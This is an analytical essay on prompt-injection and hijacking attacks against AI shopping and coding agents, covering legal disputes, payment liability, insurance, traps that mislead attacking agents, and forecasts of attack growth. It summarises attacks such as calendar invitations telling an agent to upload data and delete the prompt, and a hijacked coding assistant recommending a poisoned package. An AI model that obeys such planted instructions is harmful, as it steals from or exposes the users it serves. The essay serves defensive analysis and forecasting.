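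Suppose someone signs a mandate for an agent to buy running shoes for up to $100 before Friday. While shopping, the agent reads the fake documentation site that Zscaler investigated and tries to buy a $3 software license. The mandate doesn't cover software, so a payment firm that checks it can refuse. To pass that check, the attacker would have to sell, or pretend to sell, running shoes for $100 or less.

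A fake shop that takes $80 for shoes it never sends can still satisfy every condition in a user's mandate, and a user whose mandate is as vague as "buy what I need for the trip" has approved almost anything. Mandates work best against theft that is unrelated to the user's task. Against fake shops, payment firms have to rely on the older remedy of closing the seller's account, which drove some of the counterfeit-software trade out of business.

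Some payments would avoid these checks. Cloudflare's *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions* (2025) describes a foundation that the two companies announced that year to promote x402, a protocol named after the same 402 code. Coinbase is a cryptocurrency company. The protocol lets a program pay for a page or service as part of the request, typically in cryptocurrency and without opening an account. Small automatic payments could make settlements with publishers practical. They would also make it normal for agents to receive payment requests from web pages. A cryptocurrency payment usually has no bank that can reverse it, so a low spending limit would matter more than it does with cards.

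### Amazon v. Perplexity

Identification and payment work if both sides agree to them. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI search company, tests what a site can do about an unwanted agent sent by its own customer.

Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop through a user's Amazon account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products had no permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

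On March 9, 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to stop accessing Amazon's site while the case continued. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge thought Amazon would probably win because it had not authorized the access, even if its customers had. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, paused the order about a week later, according to Law360.

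The Ninth Circuit threw out the order on August 4. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no other federal appeals court had considered how the law applies to agents. The judges decided that the user, rather than Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. They called the assistant "a tool, not a person" (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). They also worried that Amazon's reading of a criminal law could expose ordinary people to prosecution for using an agent.

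The decision covered only a temporary order, two hacking laws and the facts before the court, and the judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman points out that courts may now examine how much an agent's provider does for its users. Past some undefined line, the provider could count as the one accessing the site. An agent that runs on the provider's servers might be closer to that line than one that runs in the user's browser.

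The judges added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its customer terms of service. In the latest ruling in the case, on September 10, the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to stop Perplexity's shopping (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Amazon then turned to those terms, filing a new version of its complaint on September 21 that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The evening before, it had begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Users saw a message saying that an unauthorized agent had violated conditions the users had accepted. Amazon said Muse didn't identify itself, but Amazon was still able to detect and block it.

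An American site can therefore still block an agent by technical means, but for now it can't count on anti-hacking law to stop the agent's developer. Whether a contract can stop the developer is undecided. The ruling gives agents part of the favorable legal climate that Storey and colleagues thought ad blockers needed. But it doesn't oblige Amazon to serve agents, and customers may give up an agent rather than risk losing their Amazon accounts.

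### Firms with several interests

Amazon cites customer safety as a reason for its blocks. It says Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says these go into secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. But Amazon also objects that agents bypass the personalized parts of its shopping pages. Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with ads. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* reports that most merchants welcome shopping by AI, while Amazon blocks outside agents and develops its own.

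The safety concern and the commercial one may both be real. One way to separate them is to ask whether Amazon would admit an agent that identified itself and stored no passwords. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that agents should "operate openly" and respect a business's decision not to take part. The second condition would let Amazon refuse even a safe agent.

Google has more roles than Amazon. It ranks pages, sells advertising beside them, writes AI answers from them, develops agents, makes Chrome and decides which pages are manipulating its AI answers. If Google penalizes a hotel for hiding praise of itself on a web page, users benefit, but Google also benefits if the hotel then buys an advertisement instead. Nothing in the policy suggests that Google enforces it for that reason, though an outsider would have trouble telling if it did.

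Cloudflare complains about Google's crawler, Googlebot, which collects pages for both search and AI. Weiss and colleagues estimate that Google supplies about 88% of referral traffic (visits that start with a link on another site), so few publishers could block Googlebot without losing many visitors. Under Cloudflare's settings, a crawler with several purposes gets the strictest rule that applies to any of them. A publisher that chose to block crawlers used for AI training would therefore block Googlebot too, and could disappear from Google's results.

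However, Cloudflare has a financial interest in the matters it reports on. It sells protection to sites and services to AI companies, and it sets the default that leads the two to bargain. It collects the payments in pay per crawl, and it lists its own remote browser among its signed agents. Cloudflare earns more if websites and AI companies trade through a network like its own than if they deal directly or use an open standard that any server can check.

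### Who is left outside

Central gatekeepers have a security advantage. In Bono's model, evidence from many surfaces favors the defender, and only a large mail provider, agent developer or network has that evidence. A small developer with 1,000 users might never see an attack before it succeeds against one of them.

That advantage comes from sharing evidence about attacks, which doesn't require the same firm to decide which agents may use the web. With Web Bot Auth, anyone can publish a key and sign requests, and any site can check the signatures. But to get onto Cloudflare's list of signed agents, applicants must comply with Cloudflare's policy. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* supports the signatures but objects that Cloudflare's version lets one company decide which agents get in.

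OpenAI can negotiate with a content network, and large sites will notice if its agent stops working. A student's open-source agent, or a tool that helps a blind person shop, has no such influence. Crawlbase, whose business depends on crawlers getting through, expects access to split into one lane for signed visitors and another for everyone else. If the second lane becomes unusable, people will have to choose among a few approved agents, some made by companies that sell advertising.

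The groups that supported Perplexity had similar concerns. EFF, joined by Mozilla and the AI research group EleutherAI, asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse the ban in its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute and the ACLU also urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. A browser maker like Mozilla has an interest in the principle that software acts for its user.

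Small sites need some of the same gatekeepers. An owner with no technical staff can't verify signatures, build a labyrinth or negotiate with an AI company. Cloudflare offers at least some of its tools free, but a default setting that these owners don't understand could hurt them, for example by turning away agents that bring customers. A hotel and a newspaper may both carry ads but have opposite interests in admitting agents.

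Rights of appeal would reduce the harm from mistakes. When Google manually penalizes a site under its policy on third-party content, it notifies the site, lets it ask for reconsideration and sometimes offers mediation. In the European Economic Area, Google ranks the disputed pages separately instead of applying the penalty, which shows that a gatekeeper can use different rules where it has to. Agent developers need a similar process when a network refuses their agents, including a stated reason and a way to correct it.

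The security case for gatekeepers is strong when they share data about attacks, or when a bank can close payment accounts. The case is much weaker for lists of approved agents, which mainly help sites choose their visitors. For example, keeping a small agent off Amazon doesn't protect its user from a hostile email.

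## Who bears the costs

Spammers cost other people far more than they earn. Rao and Reiley estimated in 2012 that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Spam's externality ratio, the cost it imposes on others divided by what it earns those responsible, was about 100. An earlier version of the paper put spam's ratio at about three times that of car theft and at least 100 times that of car pollution.

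No one can calculate the same ratio for attacks on agents until attackers' earnings are known. But the spam estimate shows which costs to look for and how easily they can exceed the money stolen.

### How the spam estimate works

About $14 billion of the total is people's time. Rao and Reiley assumed that each message that gets past the filters takes five seconds to deal with, and valued that time at $25 an hour, or about 3.5 cents per message. At that price, $14 billion corresponds to about 1.1 billion such messages a day. The other $6 billion or so is spending on defenses, including the extra servers that mail providers need to handle spam.

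The result depends heavily on the five-second estimate. Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), a critique of the paper, suggests that one second is more realistic. It also gives spammers' revenue as about $300 million. The table shows the effect of both changes, with spending on defenses held at $6 billion.

| Time per message | Cost of time | Total cost | Ratio at $200 million revenue | Ratio at $300 million revenue |
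|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | $14 billion | $20 billion | 100 | 67 |
| 2 seconds | $5.6 billion | $11.6 billion | 58 | 39 |
| 1 second | $2.8 billion | $8.8 billion | 44 | 29 |

The abstract also describes the $20 billion cost as American, but a passage that New Statesman quotes from the article describes it as worldwide. If it is American, the worldwide ratio of losses to spammer revenue would be higher. The exact ratio is therefore unreliable, but even at the lowest ratio in the table, others lose $29 for every dollar spammers take in.

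Rao and Reiley also estimated that without investment in filtering, people would receive 100 times as much spam, at a cost of more than $1 trillion. They didn't mean this literally, since most people would give up email first. Digitopoly describes the roughly $20 billion as the price of open email, which lets strangers write to anyone. Letting agents read pages and messages from strangers has a similar kind of cost.

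### Who paid to keep spam out

According to Rao and Reiley, Yahoo spent about $0.10 per user a year fighting spam, while firms that bought protection spent roughly $30 per user. A large provider can spread the cost of a filter over hundreds of millions of accounts. Between 2006 and 2012, the three largest webmail providers increased their share from 55% to nearly 85%, which Rao and Reiley attribute partly to spam.

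Digitopoly argues that security firms and the big mail providers benefit from spam and have little reason to want a permanent solution. This argument about incentives doesn't show that any of them held back in fighting spam. Mail providers also compete on the quality of their filters, so each has a reason to block as much spam as it can.

Agent developers face similar economics. Suppose testing an agent and repairing its weaknesses costs $20 million a year. That is 20 cents per user for a developer with 100 million users, but $2,000 per user for one with 10,000. A small developer can avoid much of the cost by building on a large developer's model, which has had some training against attacks. The small developer still has to design its own limits on tools, and its users depend on the large developer to repair the model.

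### Extra computation and extra confirmations

Some attacks cost developers money without stealing anything. *OverThink* (2025) describes planted text that makes a model use more computation on reasoning but leaves its answer unchanged. An attacker can put the text in a source that many people can edit, such as Wikipedia.

Another attack uses a hostile tool whose responses draw the agent into a long series of further calls. This can make a query up to 658 times as expensive, according to Tech Times' *AI Agents Can Be Tricked Into Burning Cash* (2026). The agent still completes its task, so the user may not notice. If the worst version of this attack hit one query in 10,000, a developer's average cost per query would rise by about 6.6%.

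The developer pays for this computation if its users have flat-rate subscriptions, while a business that is billed by usage pays for its own agent. A cap on spending per task would limit the cost, but it would also cut off some long tasks that users want done.

Defenses take users' time and leave some of their work unfinished. The older training methods that He and colleagues tested made agents complete fewer tasks even when nobody was attacking them. Users also spend time on confirmations whether or not there is an attack. At Rao and Reiley's rates, a five-second confirmation costs 3.5 cents, so one a day costs about $13 a year.

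Whether that is worthwhile depends on the losses it prevents. In the earlier example of an agent that meets one hijacking attempt a week, requiring approval for payments above $20 cuts the average user's loss from $52 a year to about $1. The $51 saved justifies up to about four confirmations a day. A user who had to approve ten actions a day would give up $127 worth of time a year to save $51.

In that last case the thief takes about $1 a year from the average user, who bears costs of about $128, so the externality ratio is over 120. The ratio is high partly because the defense keeps thieves' earnings low. A rising ratio can therefore mean that defenses are succeeding, that they have become too burdensome, or both.

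### Honest sites that filters block

Filters also burden people who have nothing to do with attacks, because they flag some harmless content. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Nassi, 2026) studied planted instructions that stay dormant until a condition chosen by the attacker is met. In trials on nine commercial agents, these instructions worked 43% to 83% of the time, while direct commands worked at most 3% of the time. In a separate test, a detector trained on such instructions cut the attack success rate from about 34% to 3%, at a setting that allowed it to flag 5% of harmless content.

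A 5% false-alarm rate is very high for the open web. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about one page in 124,000. In a random sample of those pages, a detector with a 5% rate would flag about 6,200 harmless pages for every page that contained an injection. Even if injections became 100 times as common, it would still flag about 62 harmless pages for every page that contained one. By comparison, the eight best mail filters in the Virus Bulletin test blocked none of the 1,177 legitimate messages.

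A shop that a detector wrongly flags may lose a sale without learning why. Developers can reduce this harm by letting the agent read a flagged page but requiring approval before it pays or sends anything. A false alarm then takes a few seconds of the user's time, and the shop still has a chance of making the sale.

Site owners also bear the cost of agents' ordinary visits. An agent uses the site's server as a person does, but it doesn't look at the ads. Suppose ads earn a publisher $10 per 1,000 page views. If agents replace 100,000 human views, the publisher loses $1,000. Ad losses are smaller than the growth in agent traffic suggests, because an agent may open ten pages to answer a question when its user would have opened two. The other eight page views add to server costs but don't replace human views.

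### Traps that make an attacker's agent pay

Defenders have long wanted to shift the burden back onto attackers. Digitopoly describes how its author once suggested that Yahoo and Google respond to phishing emails by entering false details in the criminals' forms, so that the criminals would struggle to find their real victims. The author learned that American law would treat this as an attack by the company.

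Deterrent content has the same aim, but it stays on the owner's property and works only if an automated visitor comes and reads it. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky used this approach against AI agents that break into computer networks. They hid valuable systems behind misleading information and trapped agents in loops. They also got an attacking agent to run code that could give the defender access to the attacker's machines, which is closer to the kind of counterattack that Yahoo and Google avoided.

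Tracebit, which sells decoys for detecting intruders, tested a simpler trap in July 2026. Its *Context Bombs* (2026) describes hiding a short text in a fake password or other secret. The text mentions a subject the attacker's model refuses to handle, such as dangerous biology, and the model stops working. In 152 runs with five models, the share ending in a complete takeover fell from 36% to 1%. Schneier on Security's *Hiding Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* points out that this works only on models with guardrails, and that more attackers will use models without them.

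In October, Tracebit extended the name "context bomb" to traps that mislead an agent or waste its time. These traps don't depend on guardrails. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) covers nine techniques, seven models and 773 runs. Each agent started with a low-level account in a simulated company on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and had two hours to reach objectives such as reading protected data or gaining more privileges. The comparison runs used ordinary decoys, which raise an alarm but don't try to influence the agent.

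| Result | Ordinary decoys | All nine traps added |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives reached per run | 2.48 | 0.23 |
| Runs that reached at least one | 70 of 71 | 13 of 70 |
| Model cost per objective (six models) | $1.33 | $31.10 |

The models reached 91% fewer objectives per run, and the cost per objective rose 23-fold. Most of that rise came from the drop in successes, since the cost of a run rose only 1.6- to 3.9-fold. The most effective trap against four of the models was a fake security report that described the real targets as decoys. With that report alone, these models reached an objective in 2 of 40 runs, down from 39 of 40.

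A trap that only wastes time can leave the attack intact. One set of encrypted files delayed GLM 5.3's first success from 4 minutes to 31, but the model still reached an objective in all ten runs. Even $31 is trivial to a criminal who expects to sell stolen data for thousands. The delay is more useful than the expense, because the decoys have usually alerted the defender by then. Tracebit also considers keeping agents away from their targets more important than raising their costs.

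The traps were much less effective against the strongest model, OpenAI's Astra, which still reached an objective in eight of ten runs with all nine traps in place. It took 81 minutes per run instead of 9, and its cost per objective rose from about $2.30 to about $20. Tracebit has found that more capable models are harder to deceive, and it expects its published research to end up in their training data.

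Tracebit has a commercial interest in these results, and it ran only about ten trials for each model and technique. To keep the comparison fair, Tracebit says it starts each trial in a fresh copy of the environment, after finding that agents had been using footholds left from earlier trials. The results come from a simulated company, so they show that deception can work against current agents, but not how long it will keep working.

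The same traps would be much less fair on a public website. An honest agent has little reason to open every secret in a company's cloud account, so a trap there mostly catches intruders. On a public page, a shopper's agent reads the same text as a scraper, so a trap can catch both. A site owner spends almost nothing to plant a time-wasting puzzle once, while the shopper or the agent's developer pays for the computation each time an agent tries to solve it.

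### When an agent is tricked into paying

If a hijacked agent spends its user's money, American law treats the loss differently depending on how the agent paid. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a guide by the law firm Goodwin, describes the division of losses between users and banks as largely settled. The table applies the guide's account to a payment the user never wanted.

| Payment | Main rule | Who probably bears the loss |
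|---|---|---|
| From a consumer's bank account | Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E | The user, if the user gave the agent the account credentials |
| By consumer credit card | Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z | The user, if the agent appeared to have authority, but the merchant if goods don't arrive as agreed |
| By wire, or from a business account | Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code | The customer, if the bank followed an agreed security procedure in good faith |

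Lawyers do not all agree on whether banks would be liable when a hijacked agent pays from a customer's account. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warns that purchases by AI could dramatically increase banks' liability. Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2021). A user could argue that a hijacking meets this definition, because a criminal caused the payment and kept the money. The bank could reply that the user's own agent made the payment, with credentials the user had supplied.

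A bank can't write terms that settle that argument in its favor. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, published in the Federal Reserve's Consumer Compliance Outlook, notes that an agreement can't make consumers liable for more of an unauthorized transfer than the regulation allows. But banks can restrict or forbid agents' use of their cards and accounts, according to Goodwin. If courts sided with users, some banks might do that, and users would lose convenience.

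Credit cards give users better protection against fake shops, because a user can dispute a purchase that never arrives. The card issuer credits the user, and the merchant normally bears the loss. When the merchant is the criminal, the firm that processed the payments may have to cover the loss, which gives that firm a good reason to check its merchants carefully.

Honest merchants can lose money too. A customer who dislikes what an agent bought may claim that the goods weren't delivered as agreed, and a merchant with too many disputes can face penalties or lose the ability to accept cards. Large merchants can use contracts to shift the risk to the company that provides the agent, but small ones often can't.

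The law is least clear on disputes between users and agent providers. Goodwin expects courts to decide these case by case, looking at what the user asked for, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. Visa requires providers to register, authenticate the user's instructions, enforce the limits the user set and keep records. A provider that follows these rules will probably avoid fines from Visa, but its customers can still sue it.

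Records of the payment alone may not be enough for either side to tell a hijacking from an ordinary mistake. An instruction of the kind Nassi studied can take effect some time after the agent reads it, so a provider would also need to keep a record of what the agent had read earlier.

The Ninth Circuit took the view that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. A provider could argue in its defense that, by analogy, the user also made any payment sent through the agent. But the ruling interpreted hacking laws and didn't decide who bears the loss from a hijacked agent.

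Rules about who must repay stolen money affect how much each firm invests in prevention. A provider that doesn't have to repay its users still risks losing them, but small thefts that users never notice would cost it nothing. If it had to repay every theft, it would have a direct reason to add spending limits and improve its defenses until further improvements cost more than they saved.

### Gaps in insurance

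Cyber insurance may not cover a business's losses when its AI agent is hijacked. Many policies pay only after a break-in or other unauthorized access, and FinTech Global's *Why autonomous AI could void your cyber insurance in 2026* warns that such a policy may not cover a mistaken payment made by a company's own agent. The same article notes that most insurers still cover attacks in which criminals use AI, including some payment fraud.

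A hijacked agent falls between these two cases. An outside criminal is involved but never enters the company's systems, because the agent reads the hostile text and pays with valid credentials. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) says coverage could depend on how a policy defines terms such as "unauthorized access" and "malicious activity".

Insurers are also rewriting their policies. Fenwick, another law firm, describes new AI exclusions ahead of 2026 renewals and warns that a company could hold several policies and find that none fully covers a loss. Some insurers sell specific cover for AI, but often with low limits. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* gives the example of $5 million in cyber cover that pays at most $500,000 on an AI claim. A company that lost $2 million would have to bear $1.5 million itself.

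Insurers have a particular reason to be cautious about agents. They can price thefts that happen independently because the yearly total is fairly predictable. But many agents share the same few models, so one new attack could produce claims from thousands of customers in the same week.

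## Signs of escalation and of stabilization

Insurers can't price the risk of attacks on agents without knowing how often they happen and whether that rate is changing. Forecasters have the same problem, and it helps to choose indicators in advance. The table lists eight, with what each view predicts for them and the latest reading.

| Indicator | Containment | Settlement | Escalation | Latest reading |
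|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious web pages | Rise, then level off | Little change | Keep rising | Up 32% from November 2025 to February 2026 |
| Variety of templates | Rises as filters catch the common ones | Falls as site owners adopt standard access rules | Rises quickly | 54 templates made up 95% of injections in October 2025 |
| Price of attack tools | Rises, or sellers give up | Little change | Falls while sales grow | From about $150 a month in July 2026 |
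| Success of adaptive attackers | Falls | Little change | Stays high | 31% to 95% of tasks, depending on the agent |
| Reported losses | Grow more slowly than agent use | Little change | Grow faster than agent use | No public total |
| Share of agent traffic that is signed | Rises somewhat | Rises to a majority | Stays low as agents pose as people | Unknown, though several large firms sign |
| Licensing deals against lawsuits | No clear prediction | Deals replace suits | Suits and blocking spread | More than 50 deals since 2023; Amazon is still suing Perplexity |
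| Confirmations per task | Stay limited to a few risky actions | Little change | Rise, or users turn them off and lose more | Unknown |

The settlement view is about site owners and agent developers, so the indicators that test it are deals, signatures and standard access rules. It predicts little change in several rows because hijackers have nothing to trade.

The containment and escalation views are harder to tell apart. On both views, there will be more malicious pages, with more varied wording, over the next few years, since spammers also sent more mail and varied it more while filters were containing them. The views differ on whether losses will grow faster than agent use. If agent use doubles, a 50% rise in losses would mean that defenses are improving, but a tripling would mean that they are falling behind. Nobody publishes those losses, and outsiders also lack figures for signatures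 and confirmations. Payment firms, content networks and agent developers could supply all three from their own records.

Reported losses would also be incomplete, because some successful attacks might leave victims with nothing to report. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes a criminal tool that hides instructions in a calendar invitation, which the victim's calendar adds even if the victim never accepts it. The instructions tell the agent to upload data and then delete the prompt.

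A low price for attack tools could mean either that they are cheap to produce or that demand is weak. One tool that Proofpoint examined inserts a command into a PDF to send out every spreadsheet, but the command sits in a part of the file that an agent may never process, so the attack may fail. A falling price would be better evidence of escalation if buyers also kept renewing.

Success rates depend on the test as well as the agent. Andrews cites Anthropic's 2025 tests of its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, in which attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the company's added protections and 11.2% with them. Chen and colleagues measured a 31% success rate against Claude Sonnet 5 in 2026, but their attackers had up to 64 attempts on each task, so the higher figure doesn't show that Anthropic's agents got worse. Only repeating the same test with the same number of attempts would show a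 trend.

The number of published break-ins is an even worse guide. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days. That shows weaknesses exist, but how often such reports appear depends on how many researchers are looking and when they publish.

### What moved first in the earlier contests

Spammers could buy bulk-mail software by 1995, a year after Canter and Siegel's mass advertisement and well before most people had a spam problem. They started varying their wording later, because they had no reason to misspell a drug's name until filters began to recognize it. A jump in the variety of injection templates would therefore be a sign that filters had started to hurt attackers, but it would not by itself show that the attackers were winning.

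The volume of spam was the most misleading measure because it made the problem look steadily worse during years when filters were keeping more and more spam away from users.

The volunteers who maintain ad-blocking filter lists were the first to record the conflict. In 2015, the year before Facebook disguised its ads, they made about 660 changes a month to EasyList. Counts of the sites that visibly objected to blockers were misleading, because Zhu and colleagues checked sites that detected blockers by hand and found that more than 90% showed no visible response.

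Lawsuits were also a poor guide to the outcome. Axel Springer's first case against Eyeo was partly about the whitelisting fee, so companies were already making deals when the litigation began. Those deals changed what people saw on web pages, while ten years of court rulings left ad blocking much as it was. By analogy, the terms on which Amazon admits agents should be a better sign of a settlement than its next court filing.

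People have started trading tools for targeting AI agents, as they had for spam by 1995. Injection templates still varied little in October 2025, which is consistent with few defenders filtering for injections and few attackers needing to disguise them.

### Bill Gates and the end of spam

On January 23, 2004, Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, told an audience at the World Economic Forum in Davos that "two years from now, spam will be solved." Datamation quoted a Microsoft spokesman who expected spam to become "almost an afterthought." At the time, the filtering company Brightmail estimated that spam made up about 60% of email, up from 58% in December.

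Gates hoped to make senders prove who they were, solve puzzles or pay small fees. CBS News' *Gates* describes two puzzles, one that only a person could solve and a computational one of the kind that Laurie and Clayton showed to be unworkable later that year. CRN's *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target* describes the fees.

Gates's deadline soon moved. Virus Bulletin's *Most-spammed sees end in sight* (2004) pointed out that in November 2004 he again hoped to have spam under control within two years. By then he was receiving about four million emails a day, more than anyone else in the world.

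Judged by volume, the forecast failed badly. Cluley reports in *Microsoft admits Bill Gates was wrong* that Microsoft later put spam at 97% of all email. A rise from 60% to 97% takes spam from 1.5 messages per legitimate message to about 32, roughly 20 times as many. The two companies measured different mail, but spam's share clearly rose.

Gates was much closer to being right if judged by how much spam reached people. Merill (2008), in *Bill Gates was right about spam*, reported that Gmail had caught 19,326 spam messages in 30 days, missed none and flagged nothing wrongly. That is one satisfied user's count, and Prince (2009), in *Bill Gates' Spam Solution Prediction Rings Hollow*, reported that companies still had trouble with spam in January 2009. Digital Trends' *Update on Microsoft’s Spam Solution Promise* fairly argued that the answer depends on what "solving" means, which Gates never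 specified.

Gates was also mostly wrong about what would reduce spam. Filters did far more than puzzles or fees, and Microsoft was already working on them. Within a year of the speech, the company had a filter called SmartScreen and more than 100,000 "trap" accounts on Hotmail that existed only to attract spam for study, according to InternetNews' *Gates Wants to Can Spam — Fast*.

Storey and colleagues made nearly the opposite mistake in 2017. They described the moves in ad blocking correctly but misjudged who would win. A forecast about agents could fail in either way, so it helps to record both the expected mechanism and the expected result.

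Today's developers are more careful than Gates. OpenAI and Google both say they don't expect to stop prompt injection completely. That is probably true, but it is useless as a forecast of how much harm there will be, because nothing that happens by any given date could prove it wrong.

### How fast is hostile content growing?

The 32% rise in malicious cases comes from Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026). If it continued at the same rate every three months, the yearly growth would be:

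1.32 × 1.32 × 1.32 × 1.32 ≈ 3.0

The number of cases would then triple each year and double about every seven and a half months.

The lookback by Khodayari and colleagues implies slower growth. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already had an injection. For every 100 such pages in October 2025, at least 66 had existed in October 2024, so the number grew by at most:

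1 ÷ 0.658 ≈ 1.5

The upper limit rises to 1.7 if every page without an archived copy was new. Both figures are upper limits because the earlier count omits pages that had an injection in 2024 and later lost it.

The next table projects each rate forward from February 2026. A value of 2 means twice as many cases as in that month.

| Assumed rate | Growth per year | End of 2027 | End of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
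| Google's rise, sustained | 3.0 | 7.7 | 71 |
| Khodayari and colleagues, archived pages only | 1.5 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| Khodayari and colleagues, pages without a copy counted as new | 1.7 | 2.7 | 7.8 |

The figures differ partly because they measure different things. Google's 32% covers only malicious text, meaning attempts at data theft or destruction. Khodayari and colleagues counted every kind of injection, and such attempts made up about 1% of their total. If those attempts tripled while everything else stayed the same, the total would rise by only about 2%, so both studies could be right.

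The periods also differ. Google compared November 2025 with February 2026, while the lookback covers the year before October 2025. Growth may have sped up in between, as agents became more common.

Growth was uneven even within the lookback. The shares that Khodayari and colleagues found at three, six and twelve months imply growth of up to 18% from October 2024 to April 2025, 20% from April to July, and 7% from July to October. A forecaster who extended the April-to-July rate over a full year would have predicted a doubling, while one who used the July-to-October rate would have predicted growth of a third.

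Google did not publish its counts, which adds more uncertainty. If it found 25 malicious cases in the first scan and 33 in the second, the difference could be due to chance. The 95% range for the underlying change over the three months would run from a 21% fall to a 122% rise. At the same rate for a year, that would be anything from a 62% fall to a 24-fold rise. With 2,500 and 3,300 cases, the three-month range would be much narrower, from a 25% rise to a 39% rise. Both calculations assume that the cases are independent, so the ranges would be wider if some cases were copies of the same text.

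The fastest projection starts from very few malicious pages. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion pages and found at most 151 with attempts at data theft or destructive commands. Seventy-one times as many would be about 10,700 pages, or one in 110,000. Malicious injections would then be about as common at the end of 2029 as injections of all kinds were in October 2025.

### Published forecasts about attacks on agents

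Two security companies' forecasts for 2026 can soon be checked. In its annual forecast in November 2025, Google Cloud predicted "a significant rise in targeted attacks on enterprise AI systems" (Virtualization Review, 2025). Palo Alto Networks' *6 Predictions for the AI Economy* went further, predicting that attackers would stop making humans their primary target in 2026 and try to compromise agents instead.

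The Palo Alto Networks forecast has turned out wrong. In July 2026 Proofpoint wrote that criminals had shifted toward targeting AI systems less than many security leaders expected, and suggested that they had little reason to change while attacks on people still worked so well. Tarre quotes a Proofpoint researcher as saying that most reports so far had come from research and speculation rather than real attacks. June 2026 was the worst month for phishing in more than three years, which is consistent with Proofpoint's account.

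Google Cloud's forecast has done better, though it is hard to score. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes a criminal group that used prompt injection in the spring of 2026 to manipulate AI coding assistants and the AI scanners that check software for security problems. In another case, an intruder hijacked a developer's session with a coding assistant, which then recommended a software package the intruder had poisoned. The resulting worm spread through about 100 internal code repositories at the developer's company and stole passwords and source code.

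These were serious attacks on businesses. But Mandiant belongs to Google, so the forecaster's own staff supplied the evidence, and without a count for 2025 nobody can say whether the rise was "significant." Whether the second case counts as hostile content also depends on the definition, because the intruder took over a running session rather than planting text for an agent to find.

Two forecasts from 2026 have no firm date. In April Google expected attempts at indirect prompt injection to grow in scale and sophistication "in the near future," arguing that agents had become more valuable targets and that AI was making attacks cheaper. The payment sites that Zscaler traced in July and the phishing emails that Barracuda found in October are both consistent with this forecast. In July Proofpoint expected organizations to see planted instructions in calendar invitations and malicious advertisements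 within months. Barracuda found the instructions in emails, so its discovery doesn't show whether Proofpoint was right.

The forecasts for 2027 are no more precise. *5 Bold Predictions for AI Agent Security in 2027* (Jungco, November 30, 2026) collects experts' warnings about risks ranging from rogue agents to gaps in cyber insurance. *How AI is driving cybersecurity trends in 2027* (Gibson, December 4, 2026) reports Kaspersky's prediction that attacks involving AI agents will become increasingly common, which could mean attacks on agents, attacks by agents or both.

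All of these companies sell security products, and in nearly all their forecasts they predict more danger without saying how much. Such forecasts are easy to get right because some rise is likely whichever view is correct. Palo Alto Networks deserves some credit for making a claim specific enough to be proved wrong.

### Questions for 2027 and 2029

Each of the five questions below has a threshold for the end of 2027 and a higher one for the end of 2029. A forecaster can estimate the probability of reaching each threshold and later calculate a Brier score, which is the squared difference between that probability and the result (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% for an event that doesn't happen scores 0.64, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

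No single answer would be enough to choose between the views. A yes to the first question and a no to the third would fit containment, provided payment firms had started publishing losses. A yes to both questions would fit escalation.

1. Will at least four times as many websites contain malicious instructions to agents in Common Crawl's last edition of 2027 as in its February 2026 edition, and at least 20 times as many in the last edition of 2029? "Malicious" means seeking to steal data, take money or destroy files. A published study must apply the same search and labels to both editions and adjust for their size. It must count each site once, so that one copied sentence can't decide the result, and find at least 30 such sites in the February 2026 edition. Otherwise the question is void. The thresholds fall between the slow and fast projections above.

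2. Will adaptive attackers succeed on fewer than 10% of tasks against the best-defended agent by the end of 2027, and fewer than 1% by the end of 2029? The test must come from a group independent of the agent's developer, include at least 500 tasks and allow at least 64 attempts on each. A task counts as a success for the attacker if any attempt works. The agent must be on general sale and complete at least half of the same tasks when nobody is attacking it, so that a developer can't pass with an agent that refuses to work. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the best result was 31%.

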